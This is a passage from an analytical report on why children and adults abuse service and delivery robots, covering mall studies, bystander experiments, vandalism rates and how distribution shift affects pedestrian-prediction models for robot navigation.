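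It is also unclear how much long encounters lead to abuse and how much abuse prolongs encounters. Repeatedly blocking a robot takes time, as does escalating from blocking to insults and then to kicks. A child who intends to hit the robot from the start will also stay longer than one who only wants to look at it. If the researchers fitted the formula to the full length of each encounter, it may be misleading early in an encounter, because nobody knows after 30 seconds whether the encounter will last four minutes.

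The number of children poses a similar problem. A group may encourage its members to misbehave, but a child kicking a robot also attracts other children. With only 19 cases of abuse, some perhaps involving the same children, the formula can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### A robot that moves away

The researchers used their model to help the robot leave before abuse began. A sensor system tracks the people nearby, and the software treats anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child. For each move the robot could make, the software simulates how the pedestrians around it would walk and how the children would respond, and estimates the probability of abuse. It then chooses a move that makes abuse less likely. According to IEEE Spectrum, this means that a robot at risk heads for a taller person or a more crowded area, where an adult could intervene.

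Suppose a child is at the robot in a quiet corridor with three other children. The simulation predicts that if the robot stays, two more will have joined them by the end of the first minute. If it heads for a busy shop entrance, only one other child will still be there. The formula gives a 52 per cent probability of abuse if the robot stays and 9 per cent if it leaves, so it leaves. The decision depends heavily on the simulation, because the formula can't predict how many children will follow the robot.

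When the researchers tested the planner in the mall, children abused the robot less. But *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) notes that the robot has to interrupt its task to escape, so children still disrupt its work even if nobody hits it. Part of the reduction may have come from the robot spending less time near children, which would be acceptable for a robot that cleans floors but not for one that guides families around the mall.

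The height limit suits the five- to nine-year-olds the researchers later interviewed, since most children that age are shorter than 1.4 metres. But it would misclassify some other people: the robot could treat an adult in a wheelchair as a child and move away from them, or move towards a tall twelve-year-old for protection.

The planner also relies on adults stepping in, or at least on children behaving better in front of them. A parent has a reason to stop a child, but a stranger may prefer not to get involved. Some laboratory experiments suggest that robots can encourage bystanders to help. In one, a mistreated robot's emotional reactions prompted people to intervene, and in another, the reactions came from other robots in its group. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that these experiments used small robots and involved only two people at a time, which is very different from a crowded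 mall.

### What the children said

Over 13 days, researchers obtained 23 valid interviews with children who had seriously abused the robot, including by making physical contact. Most of the children had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing it, and peer pressure was another common reason. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74 per cent (17 children) described the robot as human-like and 13 per cent (3 children) as machine-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing and that it found this stressful or painful.

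About half of the children said they thought the robot could suffer, and they abused it anyway. This makes it hard to argue that children hit it because they thought of it as an object with no feelings. They could still have felt free to hit it because there were no social consequences. A child may believe that a robot feels pain and also know that it won't hit back or complain to their parents.

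Reeves and Nass's idea that people apply social rules to machines is also compatible with this behaviour. Children sometimes bully other children, whom they see as human, so even if they treat a robot as a person, they may see it as someone they can pick on.

The interviews included only children who had abused the robot. If gentler children were just as likely to call it human-like, that belief would not explain who became abusive. The children may also have meant only that the robot had a head, arms and a voice. And a young child has good reason to say they were curious when an adult questions them just after they have kicked something.

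In other circumstances, children do hold back when a robot seems to be suffering. In an informal test by the programme Radiolab, described in IEEE Spectrum, children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a talking robot toy) upside down. They kept the doll upside down for a long time but quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried that they were hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. A Furby is much smaller than a Robovie, and these children had an adult's attention rather than a group of friends to impress.

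### How abuse builds up in a group

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) studied nine children who had seriously abused a robot, tracing each child's behavior from the first encounter until the child left. From these cases they built a four-stage model of how abuse escalates: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

The model links each stage to something other children do. The researchers tested the early stages on 12 hours of recordings with 522 children. Children were more likely to approach the robot if others were already there. They were more likely to abuse it mildly if another child had done so, and the same was true of physical abuse. To study the step from physical to severe abuse, the researchers analysed 40 hours of recordings that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Those who joined in with another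 child or were encouraged by others were more likely to escalate.

Those 363 children amount to about nine an hour. The earlier study found fewer than five abusive encounters an hour, but one encounter could involve several children, so the figures are compatible. Neither is a general rate for malls, especially if the researchers chose recordings because they contained abuse.

In a talk on the model, Yamada (2022) said that robot abuse worsens gradually, as bullying among people does, rather than starting with serious violence. If so, it should be easier to stop one child from blocking a robot than to stop five from hitting it. But the nine original cases can't show how often the early stages lead to the later ones, because the researchers selected only children who had reached the last stage. Most children who block a robot may lose interest and leave.

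The evidence that children influence one another is correlational too. Friends tend to resemble each other, so two boisterous children may both kick a robot without either influencing the other. A quiet area with no parents around could also make several children misbehave at once. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some children watch another child abuse the robot and others watch the same child leave it alone, but encouraging children to be violent would be hard to justify.

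### One research group and mainly one robot

The mall researchers didn't test how children would treat a person in the robot's place. Children might also tease a security guard who politely asked them to move and turned back whenever they refused. Without that comparison, the studies can't show how much of the abuse happened because the robot was a machine and how much because it gave way.

*Too good to be true* (2024) compared how people responded to a small humanoid robot called Nao and to a human when each offered them free gifts. Several people stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, but nobody did either to the human. People were also far more likely to ignore the robot (388 people) than the human (17). The researchers could not tell which of the many differences between a robot and a person led to the abuse. The study also used a different task and wasn't about children, so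 it supports the idea that robots attract more abuse than people do, but it doesn't show that this is why children abused the robot in Osaka.

Takayuki Kanda worked on the mall study, the interviews, the research on escalation and the later experiment on anger. According to IEEE Spectrum, the papers on the escape planner and the interviews came from the same mall experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other. They show that children repeatedly abused one kind of robot in one setting, and they give good reason to suspect that being in groups and a lack of supervision contributed.

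A Robovie's voice, head and arms may also make it more rewarding to provoke than a delivery robot without a face, but they may make it look more like something that deserves consideration. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention an earlier team who reported that boys sometimes became aggressive towards a different social robot. The problem is therefore probably not limited to one mall, but that report doesn't show how common it is.

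### Whether anger helps

Polite requests did little to stop children in the mall, and neither strong nor emotional language seemed to work well. Other attempts to make people feel sorry for a robot have also been disappointing. In the free-gift study, the robot asked people to stop abusing it, with mixed results. *Too good to be true* suggests that such requests can even encourage people who find the robot's protests funny. The team whose robot had trouble with boys did report that angry expressions helped, but only anecdotally.

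Nishiwaki and colleagues tested anger more carefully. They showed ten members of their laboratory videos of abuse from the mall and asked how they would behave if they were the robot and angry. From the answers, they designed three kinds of anger for a Robovie II:

- In furious anger, the robot turned from side to side, swung its arm and spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch, with phrases such as "Get out of the way, now!"
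- In quiet anger, it looked down, spoke in a lower but louder voice and moved its arm as if swinging a clenched fist.
- In scolding anger, it pointed at the child and lectured them in words that were slightly too difficult for their age. The researchers hoped that this would make the robot seem intelligent, because earlier work had found that people were less abusive towards intelligent robots.

The robot's software kept an anger score between 0 and 100, which rose by 2 points a second while someone blocked the robot's path and fell by half a point a second otherwise. The robot showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95. If a child blocked its path when the score was 0, it showed mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. Once the score had reached 100, it took 70 seconds without obstruction to fall below the threshold for mild anger.

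Under this rule, a child who blocks the robot for 10 seconds in every minute will never make it angry, because it calms down completely in between. In a group, one child could make the robot angry and walk away, and the next child would face that anger almost immediately. To treat children fairly, a robot in a mall would need to keep track of who had obstructed it.

The experiment involved 23 children aged seven to nine. Each child solved arithmetic problems and then had a six-minute break in a room where the robot was patrolling. They did this four times, once with each kind of anger and once with a calm robot that only repeated its requests. The researchers used the same robot each time but changed its hat and name tag so that it would seem like a different one.

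Children might not have obstructed the robot on their own, so a student working with the researchers showed them how and invited them to try. He then sat in a corner and mostly left them alone. After that, the children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times. Quiet anger and scolding didn't significantly reduce how often they blocked it.

Only furious anger differed clearly from calm requests, but the difference between fury and scolding wasn't significant, so this result doesn't show that fury works better than scolding. Fury also didn't significantly reduce the total time that children spent blocking the robot. Some children kept blocking it for a long time however it behaved, and one lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. Four children spent less than ten seconds in its way across all four breaks.

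Persistent children matter most for a working robot because they cause most of the delay. The average abusive encounter in the mall lasted about four minutes, and a robot that can't pass is delayed no matter how many times the child has blocked it. A robot that acts angry may discourage children who would have stopped soon anyway but have little effect on the persistent ones.

The interviews afterwards suggest why anger had limited effects. Thirteen children said the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. Some were frightened but still wanted to hear what it would say next. Nine called the furious robot scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot and five for the quiet one. Fear may explain the difference, but the researchers didn't measure it directly.

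More than half of the children also described differences between the robot and a person. One said that a person might hit them but robots don't, and another said that a person would be scarier and shout louder. Another said that a person would have walked around them. Doing the same may be a simpler remedy for a robot than showing anger, at least where there is enough room, because a child has less control over a robot that goes around them than over one that waits and complains.

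Unlike children in a mall, the children in the experiment had an adult's permission to block the robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have copied the student. They argue that imitation also plays a part in malls, where children often start blocking a robot after seeing others do it. But each child in the experiment was alone with the robot and a silent adult. In a group, children could find a furious robot more entertaining, and friends could dare each other to provoke it.

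The researchers are uncertain whether robots should express anger, since it may frighten a child too much, and it isn't clear who would be responsible if it did. They suggest that outside the laboratory the robot should become angry more slowly, and only after gentler methods have failed. They also see a reason to intervene, because children who learn that they can abuse a robot may become less sensitive to bullying other people. Nomura (2023), in *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction*, instead proposes ways for adults and society to respond, which would make parents and schools partly responsible for teaching children how to treat robots.

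### Withdrawing instead of reacting

If children abuse a robot to see how it reacts, it might help if the robot stops reacting. *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a tortoise-like robot that children play with by touching it. To discourage abuse, Shelly pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops all interaction for a while. When it hid for a suitable length of time, this reduced abuse while keeping the children engaged.

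The hiding time probably matters because a very short pause could become part of the game, while a long one would punish everybody who was playing nicely. Ku and colleagues describe an early design, so their result is weaker evidence than a long trial in a public place would be. Shelly also doesn't need to travel anywhere, so it can wait inside its shell until the children calm down. If a delivery robot waits in the middle of a corridor, the child blocking it has succeeded in keeping it there.

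## Adults who block, tip over or attack robots

Most of the children who abused the robot in Osaka were curious about its reactions or enjoyed provoking it. Some adults who attack delivery robots seem to have similar reasons, but adults may also resent the company that owns the robot, worry about the jobs it replaces or think it shouldn't be on the pavement. People who want the robots gone have more reason to attack them again than people who only want to see one fall over, who may soon lose interest.

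### Attacks and protests in 2026

*This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Business Times, describes attacks on delivery robots in several American cities in late 2025 and 2026. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves knocking a robot over and slamming it on the pavement.

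Uber Eats began delivering food by robot in Philadelphia in March 2026. Eighteen days later, somebody kicked one of the robots over at about midnight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Earlier that month, a pedestrian had sat on a robot during a delivery, and someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had travelled through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

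*Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, by Wilkins, reports similar incidents in Britain. Two men in Leeds threw a delivery robot into a bush, and in Sheffield someone spray-painted "off our streets" on two others.

For months, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia whenever she had time. Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, reports that police arrested her for disorderly conduct in October after she repeatedly refused their requests to step aside. She plans to contest the charge and keep blocking robots.

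### Fun, anger and protest

A video of someone kicking a robot rarely shows why they did it, but what they do next can suggest a motive. The people who knocked over the robot in Philadelphia put it back on its wheels, according to a local television report cited in Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE*. They would probably have left it lying there if they had wanted the robots off the streets.

Several of the filmed attacks took place late at night or during celebrations. The crowd in Los Angeles had gathered after the World Series, and the man in Philadelphia sat on the robot around St Patrick's Day. Alcohol and an audience may explain some of these attacks better than opinions about technology do. The robots in Philadelphia are supposed to stop work at 10 p.m., but the one somebody kicked over was reportedly still out at midnight. Keeping to that schedule might prevent more attacks than trying to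 make people like robots.

Researchers noticed playful aggression long before delivery robots were common. Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues watched people interact with robots at a public demonstration in South Korea (*How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, 2010). They called improper and violent behaviour meant to damage a robot or impede its work "bullying", and warned that it could become a serious obstacle to using robots safely. According to *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021), Salvini's team thought that people who slapped the robots were trying to engage with them socially rather than vandalise them.

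Avride, which makes the robots in Philadelphia, also attributes much of the interference to curiosity. The company told Fox News that people often step in front of a new robot to test it and usually move on within a minute or so. That would be probing, which should become less common as people get used to the robots. But Avride has a commercial reason to describe hostility as temporary, and Marvin was still blocking its robots seven months after they arrived.

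Some people say they are angry about AI. The men in Sacramento captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI", and it received nearly 2.5 million views. They may have meant it, but Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who studies how people treat robots, told the New York Times that the hope of going viral can also motivate abuse. Eunisses Hernandez, a city council member in Los Angeles, thinks people are frustrated with corporations and AI, and that a delivery robot is the closest they get to either outside the internet.

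A case from Berkeley gives clearer evidence of resentment, because the man who took the robot told police why he did it. Berkeleyside (2019) reports that officers found a delivery robot in the boot of a 45-year-old substitute teacher's car. It belonged to Kiwibot, a local start-up whose robots were common around the university. The man freely admitted taking it and said he was frustrated at seeing the robots roam the streets.

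Other people in Berkeley disliked the company without wanting to harm its robots. The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* quotes a graduate who found the robots cute but associated them with rising rents and people losing their homes. Students also objected that the workers in Colombia who supervised the robots earned less than two dollars an hour. Kiwibot's chief executive, Felipe Chávez, believed that people would be ashamed to damage the robots if the company explained why they were important, but that explanation is unlikely to satisfy people who object to the wages.

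Marvin's protest is about jobs and public space. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her as saying that the robots take work from human couriers. She also worries about their cameras and pedestrians' safety, and believes that people shouldn't give up pavements to machines as they gave up streets to cars. She told Hunt that she is careful never to block the pavement for other people.

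Marvin typically delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. She loses as much time as the robot does, so the yielding game, in which people go first to save a few seconds, can't explain why she does it. A robot that waits in front of her for a long time helps her protest, because passers-by stop to ask what she is doing.

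Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians and gives them many of the same rights, but it also requires them to give way to people on foot. Marvin had assumed that she had more rights than the robot. The robot stopped for her, as the law requires, and she got into trouble for refusing to let it continue.

People may also push a robot away to protect themselves. None of the attacks reported from Los Angeles, Miami, Sacramento or Philadelphia appears to have begun with a robot running into somebody, but a short clip could easily leave out a collision. Kiwibots occasionally bumped into people's shins, and a person who shoved one aside afterward would look like a vandal if the clip showed only the shove.

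Others may feel they are protecting their privacy. One passer-by told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the machines were "police surveillance bots". There is no evidence that the robots in Philadelphia work with the local police, but other companies have given footage from delivery robots to police. Somebody who covers a robot's cameras may consider this self-defence, even though the robot then can't see where it is going.

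### What residents complain about

In early 2026, two delivery robots, one from Serve Robotics and one from Coco Robotics, shattered the glass of Chicago bus shelters within a week of each other. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* also describes a man who said he had tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

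An Arizona woman has sued a food delivery company, alleging that its robot repeatedly struck and injured her (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). A cyclist in New Jersey says he plans to sue over another alleged collision. These claims make it harder to dismiss residents' worries as fear of something new, though they don't establish who was at fault or how often robots injure people.

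Coco said that its robots had travelled more than a million miles before one hit a structure like the bus shelter. That is somewhat reassuring, but one crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be five times as high. Coco's statement also doesn't answer the question from Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman, about what residents gain from the robots. People who never order from them still have to step around them and face any risk they pose.

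La Spata said that, in a survey, people in his ward overwhelmingly opposed more robots. Jacobs reports in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that more than 3,000 Chicago residents signed a petition to ban the robots, arguing that they clutter pavements and endanger pedestrians. But the businessman whose security camera filmed one of the crashes said that the robots didn't really bother him.

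Someone who attacks a robot may share these complaints, but the complaints don't explain any particular attack. In December 2025, people in Chicago flipped over three Serve robots named Cassius, Sandra and Valerie. Two were standing still at the time, so whoever flipped them wasn't pushing a moving robot out of the way.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Dan Ives, an investment analyst cited by The Business Times, says roughly 5,000 delivery robots operate in the United States, "mostly without incident". The number is plausible, since Jacobs puts Serve's fleet at about 2,000 and its rivals' fleets in the low thousands. But The Business Times gives no count of incidents to support "mostly without incident".

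Videos can't be used to work out how often people attack robots. If each of the 5,000 robots passed 200 people a day, there would be a million encounters daily. If one encounter in a million ended in an attack, there would be about one attack a day, and bystanders could post hundreds of videos a year even though almost everyone left the robots alone. If attacks were ten times as common but people filmed only a tenth of them, the number of videos would be about the same. View counts are even less informative, because millions of people can watch a video of a single attack.

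The best-known estimate of how often people vandalize delivery robots comes from Kiwibot's chief executive, who told The Bold Italic that the company's robots had completed 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, with vandalism reported during about 1,600 of them, or 2%. The essay, which seems to date from December 2019, doesn't include the company's definition of vandalism, so a kick that broke a wheel may have counted the same as a sticker or a shove.

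The number of deliveries is also uncertain. The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don't Trap It* (2019) put the total at more than 60,000 over two years in early November. To reach 80,000 by mid-December, Kiwibot would have had to make up to 20,000 deliveries in about five weeks, compared with its earlier average of about 600 a week. The November total may have been out of date, or one of the figures may have been too high. If 60,000 is right, the rate rises to 2.7 in every 100, so what counts as "vandalism" matters much more than the number of deliveries.

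A 2 per cent chance of vandalism per delivery can seem high or low, depending on whether incidents are counted per week or per passer-by. At that rate, a robot that makes ten deliveries a day has about a three in four chance of at least one incident in a week. If it passes 100 people on each delivery, and only one person is responsible for each incident, about one passer-by in 5,000 vandalises it. A company planning repairs needs the weekly figure, but the figure per passer-by is a better measure of how people behave around robots.

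Chicago's records suggest a much lower rate. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents there in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles. People may have been to blame for four of them, the three flipped robots and a Coco robot recovered from a canal. If a typical delivery takes two miles of travel, the robots made about 15,000 deliveries, and at Kiwibot's rate there would have been about 300 acts of vandalism. A difference this large probably has more to do with what the companies recorded and chose to report than with any difference in how people in Chicago and Berkeley treated the robots.

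Police records include only a small share of these incidents, and may include even less in cities where companies deal with damage themselves. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police told the New York Times that officers don't know about attacks unless somebody reports them. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company very rarely calls the police because it doesn't want to use their resources.

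The companies can best count attacks, because their robots carry cameras and other sensors and their staff monitor them remotely. But they have reasons not to publicize trouble that could worry investors or city councils. Avride mentioned "few cases" of vandalism in Philadelphia without giving a number. Independent researchers would need a random sample of the robots' video, including the uneventful hours, to calculate a useful rate of attacks.

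### Experiments on harming robots

Researchers can compare how willing people are to harm a robot and a person, but they can't let volunteers injure anyone. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, avoided this problem by repeating Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot. In Milgram's studies, an experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that.

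Bartneck and Hu repeated a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the learner. Twenty students and employees at a Dutch university taught the robot word combinations and gave it an electric shock after each mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms and begged them to stop. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. All 20 went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent of participants in Milgram's version, which had a human learner.

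Researchers repeated Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers were told to give another person electric shocks, with Dutch participants and a robot as the victim. They concluded that people worry less about abusing a robot than about abusing another person. That is probably right, but the comparison with Milgram's results is weak evidence for it, because his volunteers took part decades earlier and in another country. Some of the Dutch participants may also have recognised the experiment. They were following instructions, so the result can't show how many people would hurt a robot on their own initiative.

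In a second experiment, 25 students each used a torch to guide a small, light-following robot that crawled. The researchers had adjusted some of the robots to follow the light well and others to follow it badly. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot wasn't intelligent enough, and the experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill it. Students hit the less capable robots about three times as often.

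This could mean that people are gentler with robots that seem intelligent. But a single hard blow can do more damage than several light taps, and Bartneck and Hu found no significant difference in how badly people damaged the two kinds of robot. They had also hoped to measure how long people hesitated, but the camera failed to record sound for two thirds of the participants. Several students said they felt bad about what they had done, including one who said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy."

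People may also mistreat robots because they don't think robots have minds. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Keijsers and Bartneck measured how often participants verbally abused a virtual robot. Those who thought it had less of a mind gave more aggressive responses. How humanlike the robot was didn't predict aggression on its own.

The causation may be reversed. People who want to insult a robot may play down its mind to avoid feeling guilty, as people sometimes do before hurting another person. To test whether beliefs about a robot's mind affect behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether people then treat the robot differently.

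In the first of two experiments by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 193 people read online about somebody mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Some read that the robot could think and feel, and others that it only appeared to. Those who read that it could think and feel condemned the mistreatment slightly more, averaging 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96 for the others.

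In the second experiment, 67 people met Vector, a robot small enough to hold in one hand. They tried out commands and actions, including calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. They then chose one of four reviews for the researchers to display beside it at an open day. Two of the reviews were condescending, and one called Vector "just a silly little robot". People who had read that Vector could think and feel were no less likely to humiliate it.

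This suggests that people's principles have little effect on how they treat a robot, but there are other explanations. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. People may also have doubted the description of Vector as having a mind. In a pilot study with 51 other people, those who read that description rated Vector's ability to think and feel at only 2.64 out of 5, while the others rated it at 1.90. Choosing an unkind review is also much milder than physically attacking a robot, so the result may not apply to attacks.

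### Whether bystanders step in

Delivery robots usually travel without staff nearby, so only passers-by can intervene when someone attacks one. Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, found a robot lying face down and set it upright. Three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot and tried to stop him. The man told the robot "You suck" and kicked it again.

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues staged a milder attack for 48 participants. Each participant sat at a table with a toy robot called Cozmo and a young man who was secretly working with the researchers. They were supposedly testing a game for learning Braille. After the experimenter left the room, the man insulted Cozmo each time he made a mistake. Later he also lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over.

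Most participants intervened to help the robot. Other studies have found that children step in during 20 to 25 per cent of bullying episodes among their peers. However, people may find it easier to protect a toy on a table because it is less risky than confronting a drunk stranger, especially when there is nobody else they can wait for to act.

Cozmo did not respond to the abuse in some sessions, shut down for 15 seconds in others, and displayed sadness or anger in the rest. Participants were most distressed when it shut down. Tan and colleagues also varied whether the robot celebrated the players' correct answers and looked sad about their mistakes. People who met this more sympathetic robot were more likely to report on the questionnaire that they had intervened, but people who met the indifferent one were more likely to be observed moving it in response to the abuse.

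Researchers at Yale University had robots react sadly when another robot was abused, IEEE Spectrum reports, but this would do little to help a delivery robot on its own.

### Attitudes and behaviour

Public surveys about delivery robots usually measure whether people like the robots or feel safe around them. For *Robots Among Us*, students asked 82 pedestrians in San José about their first reaction to a robot, how safe they felt and whether they were interested in deliveries. The answers can help a city decide whether to allow robots, but they don't show who would attack one.

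Ouellette asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot. One in five said they would consider aggression for $100. This may overstate how many passers-by would attack a robot, because almost nobody on the street offers them money, and considering something in a survey is easier than doing it in public. The figure could also be too low, since people may not want to admit that they would do it for nothing, and they can't easily predict what they would do with friends cheering them on.

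People who feel a strong urge to attack a robot often don't act on it. The woman who wrote the Bold Italic essay admitted that she badly wanted to kick a Kiwibot over and watch its wheels spin. She never did, partly because the robots had cameras and partly because she didn't want to make life harder for the workers in Colombia who supervised them. Her second reason suggests that some people hold back out of consideration for a robot's human supervisors, even if they feel none for the robot.

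## What the difference does to models trained on human crowds

By the earlier estimate, about one passer-by in 5,000 in Berkeley vandalised a delivery robot, which is too rare to have much effect on a navigation model's average error. Small differences in who waits, turns aside or stops to look matter more for prediction because they can arise in any encounter. How much they affect predictions depends on what has changed since the model was trained.

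### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let s be the situation (the positions and speeds of everyone nearby), and let y be a person's next movement. A predictor fitted to recordings estimates p(y | s), the probability of movement y in situation s. Let p(s) be how often situation s occurs in the recordings.

A robot can change how often people encounter a situation, p(s), without changing how they behave in it, p(y | s). Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a robot driving at 0.4 metres per second moves much more slowly than most pedestrians, and people on a busy street seldom end up behind someone that slow. They may treat the robot as they would treat a slow person, but the model's training data contains few examples of how they do that.

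When people respond to a robot differently than they would to a person in the same situation, p(y | s), the probability of response y in situation s, changes. This is called concept shift. For example, someone who is 0.3 metres ahead of another pedestrian usually stays ahead, but may let a robot in the same position and moving at the same speed go first. Training on more recordings of human crowds won't help, because it only makes the model more confident in the wrong response.

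**Responses that depend on the robot's policy.** People's behaviour y can depend on the robot's policy π as well as the current state s, so it follows p(y | s, π). For example, people may treat two identical robots at the same place and speed differently because one has always stopped for them and the other has always kept going. Changing the policy then changes how people behave. *L2B* (2020), which trains a robot by reinforcement learning, treats the crowd's policy as unknown but fixed. This assumption fails if people change their behaviour as they learn how the robot acts.

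Whether a change counts as a new situation or a new response depends on the model's input. If engineers add a label to the input s for whether the other walker is a robot, every encounter with a robot becomes a new situation. But the label helps only after they have trained the model on enough examples that include it.

Some predictors also take the robot's planned movement as an input. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, write such a predictor as P(a_H | a_R, s, C), where a_H is what people do, a_R is what the robot plans to do and C is the surroundings. It can represent a pedestrian who slows down because the robot is speeding up, but not what that pedestrian remembers from last week, unless engineers add this history to the input. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that data from a working robot depend on its predictor, because the robot used it to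 plan its movements.

### How a standoff happens

In the earlier example, a walker is 4 metres from a crossing point and a robot is 4.4 metres from it, both moving at 1.4 metres per second. In recordings of human pairs, whoever is ahead almost always goes first, so a model fitted to these recordings might predict a 5 per cent chance that the walker waits.

Suppose that the robot loses 1.5 seconds if it waits and the walker goes, and 6 seconds if both wait. It loses nothing if it goes and the walker waits. If both go, the robot has to make an emergency stop, which is as bad as losing 20 seconds. If q is the chance that the walker waits, the robot's expected loss is 1.5 + 4.5q seconds if it waits and 20(1 − q) seconds if it goes. When q is 5 per cent, these are about 1.7 and 19 seconds, so the robot waits.

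The true chance may be closer to 13 per cent, the share of leads that volunteers gave up to a robot that made room, or to the 40 per cent they gave up to one that never did. At 40 per cent, the robot loses 3.3 seconds by waiting and 12 by going. Waiting remains the better choice until the chance reaches about 76 per cent. The model's error doesn't change the robot's decision, but the robot and the person end up facing each other in 40 per cent of these encounters instead of 5.

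The predictor can then make things worse. Once the person has stood still for a few seconds, the model may predict that they will stay there, because it has learned that standing people tend to do so. The robot then sets off. If the walker has meanwhile concluded that the robot is waiting for them, both start together and both stop again. *Winding Through* (2021) calls a problem of this kind a "reciprocal dance" and attributes it to predictors that assume everyone keeps their course and speed, which leaves out cooperation. A model trained on human pairs includes cooperation, but only the kind that people offer each other.

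Nakamura and colleagues measure the effect of a misprediction as regret, the reward for the best action in hindsight minus the reward for what the robot did. In the standoff, the robot lost 6 seconds that it could have saved by going, so its regret is 6 seconds. A wrong prediction can be harmless. In one of their trials, a robot mispredicted where a person would walk but still reached its goal, while in another, a misprediction led to a collision.

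The calculation holds the person's actions fixed, so it assumes the walker would still have waited if the robot had gone. That is reasonable if the walker stopped out of caution, but not if they stopped because they saw the robot slow down.

### How a robot changes its own training data

Suppose a delivery robot always stops when somebody is in its way, and engineers retrain its predictor every month on the previous month's encounters. In the first month, 10 per cent of passers-by step in front of it. Each month after that, a tenth of the remaining people discover that it always stops and begin stepping in front of it too. The share rises to 19 per cent in the second month, 27 per cent in the third and 52 per cent in the seventh.

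The retrained model is always within 9 percentage points, so it looks fairly accurate throughout. But as it predicts more interruptions, the robot stops earlier and more often, so more people can see it stop. Some may then go from taking priority to blocking it for fun, as the children in Osaka did.

The new recordings also lack the most useful comparison, which is how people respond when the robot creeps forward instead of stopping. Because the robot always stopped, the data can't distinguish people who would have stepped aside if it had kept coming from people who would never have moved.

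The opposite can happen when a robot rarely gives way. It records people stepping aside, its next model predicts that people will step aside, and its planner drives more boldly. The robots in Seoul seldom went around anyone, so a model fitted to those encounters could be dangerous in a city where people had never come across a robot, or on a robot without a horn.

The monthly figures are only an illustration, since the field studies didn't measure how fast people learn. People in Seoul were still giving way after 18 months, so blocking isn't inevitable.

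### How few recordings include a robot

*Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation* (Daulatabad and Nath, 2024) calls it "questionable whether a human navigating among humans is an adequate proxy for a robot". One of its examples is that people can tap another pedestrian on the shoulder, but it isn't clear that they would tap a robot, or that the robot would notice. Daulatabad and Nath instead drove a robot by joystick through a university hallway and trained their model on two hours of video from one day. As with some of the robots in Seoul, the people in that video were responding to a human driver.

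Agrawal and colleagues compare PeRoI, their own dataset, with two widely used ones by counting the paths that a robot influenced.

| Dataset | Recorded paths | Counted as robot-influenced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 750 | 0 | 0% |
| JRDB | 1,786 | 28 | 1.57% |
| PeRoI | 18,669 | 3,071 | 16.45% |

The PeRoI figure seems to include people who walked past a robot without reacting, although the paper describes all these paths as ones on which the person reacts to the robot. About 1,080 people did react, which is still almost 40 times as many as in JRDB, but only about 90 of them were reacting to a moving robot, the remote-controlled Go1.

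### Adding a robot to the social force model

Before PeRoI, three of the same researchers tried to work out how strongly a robot repels people. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, added a robot force to the social force model and called the result the Social Robot Force Model. In both models, the push on a walker from somebody nearby is

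f = A exp((d − x)/B) ψ

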